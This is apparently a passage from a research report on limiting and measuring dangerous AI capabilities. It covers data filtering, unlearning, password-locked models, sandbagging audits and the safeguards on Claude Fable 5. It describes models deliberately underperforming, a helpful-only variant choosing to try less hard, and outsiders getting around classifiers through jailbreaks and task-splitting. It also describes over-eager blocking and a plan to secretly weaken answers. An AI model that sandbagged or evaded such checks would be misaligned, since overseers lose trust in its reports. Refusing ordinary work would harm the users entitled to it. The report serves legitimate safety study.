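Anthropic has run a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data with the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it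 measures the change relative to chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Both descriptions are accurate, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage. Filtering therefore reduced the hazardous knowledge but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge further training would restore.

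Their experiment also showed that deciding what to remove is hard. On artificial test documents, the most accurate classifier they tried was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just ahead of a much smaller model trained for the task. But when they used a prompted classifier to double-check the small model's decisions during real filtering, the hazardous score rose slightly. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ from the artificial documents, and that a written definition of harm misses distinctions that a model can learn from examples.

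Removing whole documents also discards useful text, since a long textbook may contain only one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tests filtering individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens suppressed medical knowledge with less loss of other abilities than filtering documents. It multiplied the computing needed to learn the medical material by 7,000 and preserved ability in related fields.

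### Changing the data to change behaviour

Developers can also edit pretraining data to change what a model tends to do, an approach sometimes called alignment pretraining. Besides filtering the data, *Safety Pretraining* rewrites unsafe web pages as safer accounts of the same material and adds artificial documents that teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. The aim is to build safe habits from the start, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove after pretraining. A model could still learn a lot about a dangerous subject from the rewritten pages.

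Some edits could affect both capability and propensity. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out of the training data research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model not trained on these papers might be worse at deception and sabotage, and also less inclined to attempt them. This is only a proposal, and the same papers would presumably be useful to a model that helps with safety research.

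### Reducing cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to weaken a chosen ability in at least one commercial model. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it limited access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because that model was skilled at finding security flaws. According to ITPro, Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.7's cyber abilities: "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" means reducing them more than the model's other abilities. The statement doesn't include the method or any measurement of the effect.

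In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, the blogger thezvi judged that Opus 4.7 was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but similar in cybersecurity. Anthropic's attempt to hold back that ability may have worked, or the training may have done little for security work anyway. Telling the two apart would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempted reduction. Anthropic also released the model with detectors that block high-risk security requests.

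### What legitimate users lose

Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology usually removes some of its knowledge of ordinary biology too. RMU largely preserved the models' scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered their scores in introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the retain set of Wikipedia articles, which gave the method little information about which nearby knowledge to protect. They had collected biology and security texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text too close to the forget set restored the knowledge it was meant to remove.

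RMU is also imprecise, because it pushes all the activations for hazardous text in the same random direction, regardless of which features carry the dangerous content. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this is poorly suited to knowledge that overlaps inside the network, and proposes disturbing only selected features. More precise methods should reduce the damage, but they cannot help where the harmful and useful knowledge are the same. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

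The good general scores in *Deep Ignorance* offer biologists only limited reassurance. The researchers tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That omission is reasonable when testing whether a filter spares unrelated knowledge, but it leaves little evidence of how much a virologist would lose. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary chemistry and biology, and found that performance in these subjects fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

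Access tiers are one solution. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. With unlearning, this takes little extra work, because the developer already has both versions. With filtering, the developer would have to pretrain a second model on the full data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests making use of filtering's main weakness, which is that the model can still use the filtered material when given it. A company could keep that material in a database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user. This works only while the company controls access to both the model and the database.

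### Whether a model can work out what it never learned

Deeb and Roger define complete removal in a way that makes the limits of filtering easier to see. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had truly lost the date would not be predictably different.

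The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. But a strong chemist can often work out from general principles why a reaction failed without having read about that reaction, and a strong enough model might do the same from ordinary textbooks. Even a perfect filter, one that removed every document on the subject, would then leave the model able to answer some of the questions.

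This problem is probably worse in cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on reading code carefully and noticing what its author overlooked, and so does fixing bugs. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but removing the underlying skill would ruin the model for programmers. The evidence for filtering comes mostly from small models and tests of factual knowledge in biology, so it doesn't establish how well filtering would limit a model that reasons much better.

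Tools make the missing knowledge even easier to replace. A filtered model with a web browser can look up what it never learned, just as the models in *Deep Ignorance* used the abstracts in their prompts. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person could run the same search, so the model might add little. It could add more if the hard part is understanding and combining the results, because filtering leaves the model's general ability to do this largely intact.

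## Models that hide an ability, and tests that try to bring it out

If a model still fails every virology question after dozens of prompts and further training, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester's methods may be too weak to bring it out. With an ordinary model, the tester has no known right answer to check against. Some researchers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves and check which methods find it.

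*Password-locked models*, a forum post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives two reasons to build such models. Researchers can use them to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Companies have cheated on tests before, as Volkswagen did when it hid its cars' high emissions.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

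A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a particular string and badly when it doesn't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, locked models on several tasks, including programming and competition mathematics. For programming, they worked in three steps:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek on good solutions, to make it as strong as possible at the task.
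2. They trained a much smaller and weaker model to imitate those solutions. It attempted the problems but did far worse.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model on both models' answers, with the strong answers for questions that contained the password and the weak answers for questions that didn't.

The locked model then programs about as badly as the small one until it sees the password. Its score with the password shows how much ability there is to find, so researchers can calculate how much of it a method recovers without the password:

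R = (A_after − A_locked) / (A_password − A_locked)

where each A is an accuracy. If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score to 55% has recovered 90% of the gap.

The calculation makes sense only if the password doesn't supply the skill, as a pasted textbook chapter might. A meaningless password meets this condition because it contains no information about programming.

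### How many examples it took

Greenblatt and colleagues next trained the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. One solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, so this result is about as clear a sign of a suppressed ability as further training could give. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples. A single-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

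Training a locked model on one kind of mathematics problem unlocked the other kinds, even when each kind had its own password. On MMLU, the results varied more by subject. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective, so a tester needs at least some good answers from the hidden area.

Poor examples limited how much ability the locked models recovered, and adding more of them did not remove that limit. Models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which tried to bring out dangerous abilities by training on answers from an earlier Claude. This problem should grow as models become more capable than the people who write the examples, because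 even the best examples may then be worse than what the model could do.

A tester who lacks good examples but can recognise good answers can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its answers, choosing correct ones where they could. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It worked worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never solved a problem. If a model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer to reinforce.

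*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform deliberately could keep doing so despite reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but that training on benign example answers quickly restored their ability.

Locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock, because the researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into them. An ability that a model had picked up in pretraining and never shown would probably be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues explored this with very small networks that learned to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards, but they did unlock, and the number of examples was still small.

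### The auditing games

A model is sandbagging when it performs below its ability on a test. It might do this as a strategy of its own or because someone trained it to. It could also happen by accident, for instance if a developer tried to remove the ability with a shallow unlearning method that left it in place.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding an ability, but an outside evaluator doesn't know this in advance and has to avoid mistaking a weak model for one that is sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators do without that knowledge. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which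 tests.

Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers built from Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless given a password. Cedar did this on many tests, while Oak did it only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd habits. Baobab used too many double negatives (as did Oak), and Maple sometimes switched languages while it reasoned. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with inactive layers added to make it look bigger.

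The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' activations. It then had 80 more person-hours, in which it could also train the models, using up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
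|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The team even wrote in the first phase that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates. One blue team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results show how each method can fail.

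**Reading transcripts.** Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. Baobab scored 49.9% on hard science questions, and an AI transcript-analysis tool treated a score so close to half as possible evidence of deliberate underperformance. The blue team could compare Yew with a trusted, ordinary copy of the same Llama model, but still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected the models under test to be more capable than that copy.

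The blue team tried changing the prompt by adding worked examples and using 16 system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. It expected models with hidden abilities to show unusually large gains. But Cedar gained less than Yew, and different benign models improved with different prompts. The method worked only on Oak, whose eight-point gain on the hacking exercises correctly raised suspicion.

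The team trained probes on the models' activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, then ran them on the models' test answers. Cedar's scores were clearly high across many tests, and they fell when the researchers later supplied the password. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the evidence about Cedar. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other work in which probes gave different results from model to model and transferred poorly between kinds of deception.

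The blue team took one question that a model had found hard, trained the model on a Claude Opus model's correct answer to it, and tested the model again. Cedar then scored higher than it had with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but the researchers tried it later and Oak gained about 35 points. They concluded that one example of the right task was enough to remove the sandbagging in every case.

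Such a gain can include more than the ability a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from new learning or from ordinary improvement that any model might show. Baobab, which wasn't hiding any ability, gained ten points on the science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to near 100% after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

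The task the example came from also mattered. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because it had learned to underperform broadly. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. A tester who doesn't suspect the right subject could therefore miss a narrow restraint.

The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies had brought out hidden abilities with this kind of training, possibly because their training examples were closer to the tests.

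Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on training away possible sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it is there. This is sensible when measuring a dangerous ability, since a false alarm leads only to some extra training. The approach doesn't help where no one can write a correct example, as with open-ended research, and it might fail if a model performs well whenever it detects training and holds back elsewhere. The sandbaggers in the game had no such strategy. They had learned to underperform automatically, without needing to reason about it in writing. A model that had to plan its underperformance might reveal the plan in its reasoning, or might adapt to the tests and be harder to catch.

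### Unlocking a model by editing its activations

Further training may itself teach a model something. Steering, which edits the model's activations, avoids this problem. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that an earlier comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), found that prompting and further training could bring out hidden abilities but steering could not. Le and colleagues argue that the comparison used the wrong kind of steering.

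Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount of a direction v to the activations h. Le and colleagues instead set the position along that direction to a chosen value t:

h′ = h − (h·v)·v + t·v

The second term removes whatever was there, and the third puts in the value found when the model answers honestly. In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Erasing the direction, the edit that removes refusals from many chat models, sets the position to zero, which is below this threshold. That edit recovered only 26% of the gap, while setting the position to its honest value recovered nearly all of it.

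Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for a Gemma model. Adding random noise, another proposed method, failed on all eleven models. Taylor and colleagues had also found noise unreliable. In their tests, the best score under noise averaged about 9% above normal when a model was sandbagging and 4% above normal when it wasn't.

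A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden answers to the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. An auditor could therefore look for a restraint on hazardous knowledge without using hazardous material.

However, the honest value of t for these eleven models came from running them with the password, which an auditor wouldn't have. Le and colleagues suggest that an honest prompt or a few honest examples could replace the password. They also found that prompting, training on examples and reinforcement learning each hide an ability along a different direction, so an edit made for one does not work on another. The method failed on models that had undergone circuit breaking, because later layers scrambled the activations again after each edit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that explaining how sandbagging works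 could also help a bad actor train models that resist being unlocked.

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make one model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right without such a cue and 4% with one. Guessing would have scored about 25%, and a model can hardly do so much worse than that unless it can identify the right answers, so the low score is itself evidence of the hidden ability. Such an ability is harder to detect in Cedar and Oak because they imitate a weaker model's scores.

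### The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5

A commercial model has no known password, so its developer has no such ceiling to compare with. The closest substitute is a helpful-only variant, which is trained to assist without refusing.

Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 for three groups of biological and chemical tests: experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, trials of how much it improved people's attack plans, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons and for an exercise in which biologists designed a defence against a crop disease, because refusals did not lower performance on those tasks. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar". That is plausible, but the two versions differ in both harmlessness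 training and stage of development, so either could explain a difference in ability.

Even a model that doesn't refuse tasks can score below its ability. On one long virology task, the helpful-only version scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic doesn't believe the newer model knew less; its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks. The testers' skill also mattered, as experts got more out of the model on chemistry tasks than less experienced users did.

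Anthropic also looked for sandbagging. It had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, and a researcher read the nine that scored above set thresholds. Eight came from the helpful-only version. In six of those, it considered refusing but made a real effort. In the other two, which involved evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard. In the ninth transcript, a model declined to cheat on a speed test.

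The sample included 1,700 transcripts from the helpful-only version, so these eight make up about 0.5%. Anthropic concluded that the hesitation probably had little effect on its results, for three reasons. In the cases Anthropic found, the model did not refuse or do clearly worse work. It usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers. Several of the most important tests were also not harmful enough to make it hesitate. The last reason is the strongest. The transcript review is weaker evidence because it could catch only underperformance that left traces in the text. Cedar left no traces that the blue team could find. However, Cedar had been specially trained to underperform, and there is no sign that Mythos 5 had been.

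Anthropic then ran an automated audit of both versions. An AI investigator (itself a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8) investigated each about 1,450 times, trying to provoke bad behaviour in a range of invented situations. The helpful-only version still very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It would say that an AI system should not help with a request and then help anyway.

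The mismatch suggests that the training changed the model's behaviour more than its ability to recognise harm, much as Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models. A helpful-only variant is therefore another trained model, not the model as it was before safety training. It can keep some of the old restraint and also show new behaviours.

A helpful-only variant could score poorly because it lacks the ability, as Yew did, because it is holding back, as Cedar was, or because its answers are too brief for the marking scheme, as Mythos 5's were in virology. The training that removes refusals could also have damaged the ability, as the falling scores in the auditing game suggest. A developer could check for such damage fairly easily by giving the helpful-only variant and the final model the same harmless biology questions, which neither should refuse.

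## One model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 release comes close to a natural experiment, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. If Fable scores lower than Mythos on the same test under the same conditions, the cause must be the safeguards around the model.

Few people could compare Fable and Mythos directly. Anthropic published security scores for Mythos but not for Fable, and most outside testers had access only to Fable. The evidence therefore comes mainly from two indirect comparisons. One compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered Fable's blocked requests at launch. The other compares two scores for Fable, one that includes Opus's answers and one that counts every block as a failure.

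### How the classifiers work

Fable launched with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus answers instead. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. In some other Claude products, the fallback is always on.

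For cybersecurity, a probe on Fable's internal activity screens all traffic. Sending only the conversations it flags to a second language model keeps the cost down. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the filtering system Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 catches harmful prompts more reliably than the previous one and costs far less to run.

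To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and added attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

Even accurate classifiers produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The probe flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and the second model then confirms 99% of the harmful requests it sees and 10% of the harmless ones. The system blocks about 980 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 80% of its blocks are mistakes, even though it blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests.

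Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get answers to harmless requests. Legitimate users also have more requests blocked as a result.

### What a block costs in cybersecurity and biology

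Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on several security tests. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. It can capture up to 16 flags, which range from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. When the test software prompted models to continue if they stopped early, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

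Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, so f, the share of blocked requests in the formula for delivered performance, is about 0.993. If Opus handled the flagged episodes from the start and Mythos's average applied to the other three, Fable would average

0.007 × 10.75 + 0.993 × 5.56 ≈ 5.6

flags, almost exactly the same as Opus alone. In practice, the safeguards flagged an episode only after 27 turns on average, so Fable did some work before the switch. That work probably did not get it far. When a block ended the attempt instead of bringing in Opus, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity evaluations.

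The cost of a block depends on how much weaker Opus is at the task, and this varies greatly:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description, on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw in open-source software and gains at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Firefox 147: turns known crashes into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

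Switching to Opus makes little difference to someone who only wants to reproduce a known flaw, but it cuts the success rate for building a working Firefox attack by about nine tenths. The classifiers do the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well Opus does each task. Anthropic evidently wants attackers to lose a lot of help, but defenders who need to prove that a flaw is serious lose the same help.

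Biologists also get less help from Fable than from Mythos. In blinded comparisons, scientists at Anthropic, which made the models, preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

### Average scores and specialist scores

Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. The equal performance is plausible, since the same network produced every answer. But the 95% figure comes from early data, averages over all users, and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had ten requests and blocks fell at random, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers blocked about 0.5% of requests. In practice, blocks depend on the subject, so a virologist may see one with almost every question even if a novelist never does.

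Benchmarks show how uneven the effect is. A DeepLearning.AI report, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, collected results from several outside testers. One of them, Vals AI, tests models on economically useful tasks. It let Opus answer the blocked questions and then recalculated the scores with every block counted as a failure:

| Test | With Opus's answers | With blocks as failures |
|---|---|---|
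| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The classifiers barely changed the overall index, but they lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 37.62 points from 93.18, a loss of about 40% of the correct answers. Fable fell from second place to 94th on that test. A buyer who read only the overall index would think that the classifiers hardly mattered, which may be true for most office work.

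The higher figures are not Fable's own scores, because they include Opus's answers. The two GPQA scores do, however, make it possible to estimate what each model contributed. With a for Fable's success rate on the questions that got through and b for Opus's success rate on the blocked ones,

(1 − f)·a = 0.5556

(1 − f)·a + f·b = 0.9318

Subtracting the first line from the second gives f·b = 0.3762. Neither a nor b can be more than 1, so f, the share of questions the classifiers blocked, must be between about 38% and 44%. Opus got at least about 85% of the blocked questions right, and Fable got at least 89% of the others right.

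On exam questions like these, a scientist with the fallback on loses little accuracy, because Opus usually gets the answer right. A developer whose software receives plain refusals loses two in every five correct answers. Neither score measures the underlying model, because neither shows how Fable would have done on the questions it was kept from answering.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended scores. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, but still came first with a score of 64.9. Fable also set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, although the classifiers blocked 9% of them. If Mythos is better than Opus at the blocked questions, these scores understate what the network can do.

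The results on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for agents, are harder to interpret. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over. The switch to Opus may have lowered the pass rate, or the diverted tasks may have been harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% of the full set, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for it than the rest. They could still have been harder for Fable, but GPT-5.5's results make the switch a more likely cause.

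The published figures for Agents' Last Exam do not quite fit together. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and had an overall pass rate of 22.0%. If Opus had taken over in 35% of the tasks, the overall rate should have been

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

An overall rate of 22.0% would mean that Opus took over in only about 15% of them. The 35% figure may measure something other than completed switches, such as the share of tasks with at least one flag.

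Testers also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a log entry separate from the answer, so testers had to search the logs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

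*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. That is fair for testers who had only the public version, but others measured the same network without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic gave early versions of Mythos 5 to the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as often as the earlier Mythos Preview. The report's more convincing point is that any score measured with the classifiers on could change, since Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

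### How hard the classifiers are to get around

A classifier limits a determined user only if it is hard to evade. To test this, Anthropic wrote security tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if Fable failed, the cause would be a refusal or a block, not a lack of skill.

Anthropic then had an automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, try to get other models to do these tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach after being blocked. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable, even though Fable has the most capable network of the three.

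People also had little success at jailbreaking the safeguards. In a public contest, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. In a private contest, participants made about 2,000 attempts on Fable itself and found none. The contests tested the safeguards less severely than a real attack would, because participants could not automate their attempts through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

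The AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that made Fable answer single questions about offensive security. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute warned against using these times to judge how strong the safeguards are, because it was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

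Attackers can also split a forbidden job into pieces that look innocent. Trajectory Labs, a security testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. It never got a complete attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, it split the job into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules permit, and four of these sessions produced a working attack. Each time, a weaker model without Fable's safeguards had to supply the decisive steps.

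Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the testers gained little from Fable's greater ability. This could be tested directly by giving the same testers only a weaker model and counting the attacks they complete.

### The restraint that users could not see

On most subjects, users could see when Opus had replaced Fable. But for requests about building frontier AI models, Anthropic first planned to secretly weaken Fable's own answers. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

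Only 0.03% of all requests were affected, but the share could be much higher among the organisations concerned. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably send much more than an average customer, which would lower that share but still leave it far above 0.03%.

Anthropic wanted the restriction because it worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that technical enforcement would stop the developers "most willing to violate these terms". Neither is a reason to hide the restriction, though secrecy would presumably have made it harder to evade, since a visible block shows an attacker which wording failed.

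Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models so underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the plan strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their research.

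Anthropic could reply to Neyshabur that the limit targeted a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models, so medical research should not have triggered it. But classifiers make mistakes, and a scientist whose work was misclassified would have had no way to notice the weakened answer or complain about it. This seems a stronger objection than a general dislike of secrecy, because it applies even to users Anthropic wanted to help.

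Anthropic gave way late on the evening after the release and announced the change to a visible fallback, Understanding AI reports. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined the new classifiers.

The reversal made the fallback visible, which addressed the secrecy but not another objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Whether the restriction makes the world safer depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down, which no test of the model can show.

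### False alarms and the June suspension

At launch, Fable's classifiers blocked some ordinary questions. The day after the release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. About a day later, the same question got a normal reply. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

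Standard tests of over-refusal barely detect this problem. Anthropic reports that Fable, with its classifiers and model switching enabled and no system prompt, refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A request that Opus answers presumably does not count as refused, so a classifier can raise many false alarms without affecting the score. To find these false alarms, testers would need to separately count the requests that fall back to Opus.

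The blocks in biology were mostly deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Useful and dangerous biology are also hard to separate. For example, the blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with similar research could look much like a request for help with a poison.

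On 12 June, three days after the launch, Fable and Mythos became unavailable to everyone. The US government had placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

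Anthropic said the bypass had not exposed any of Mythos's special abilities. When it ran the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8 and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. If Anthropic is right, the fallback model could have written everything the researchers got from Fable.

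A bypass can therefore be a real failure of a classifier without giving the user any unusual capability. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an actual attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. A jailbreak that unlocked most of Mythos's hacking ability would score high on the first two.

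The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging.

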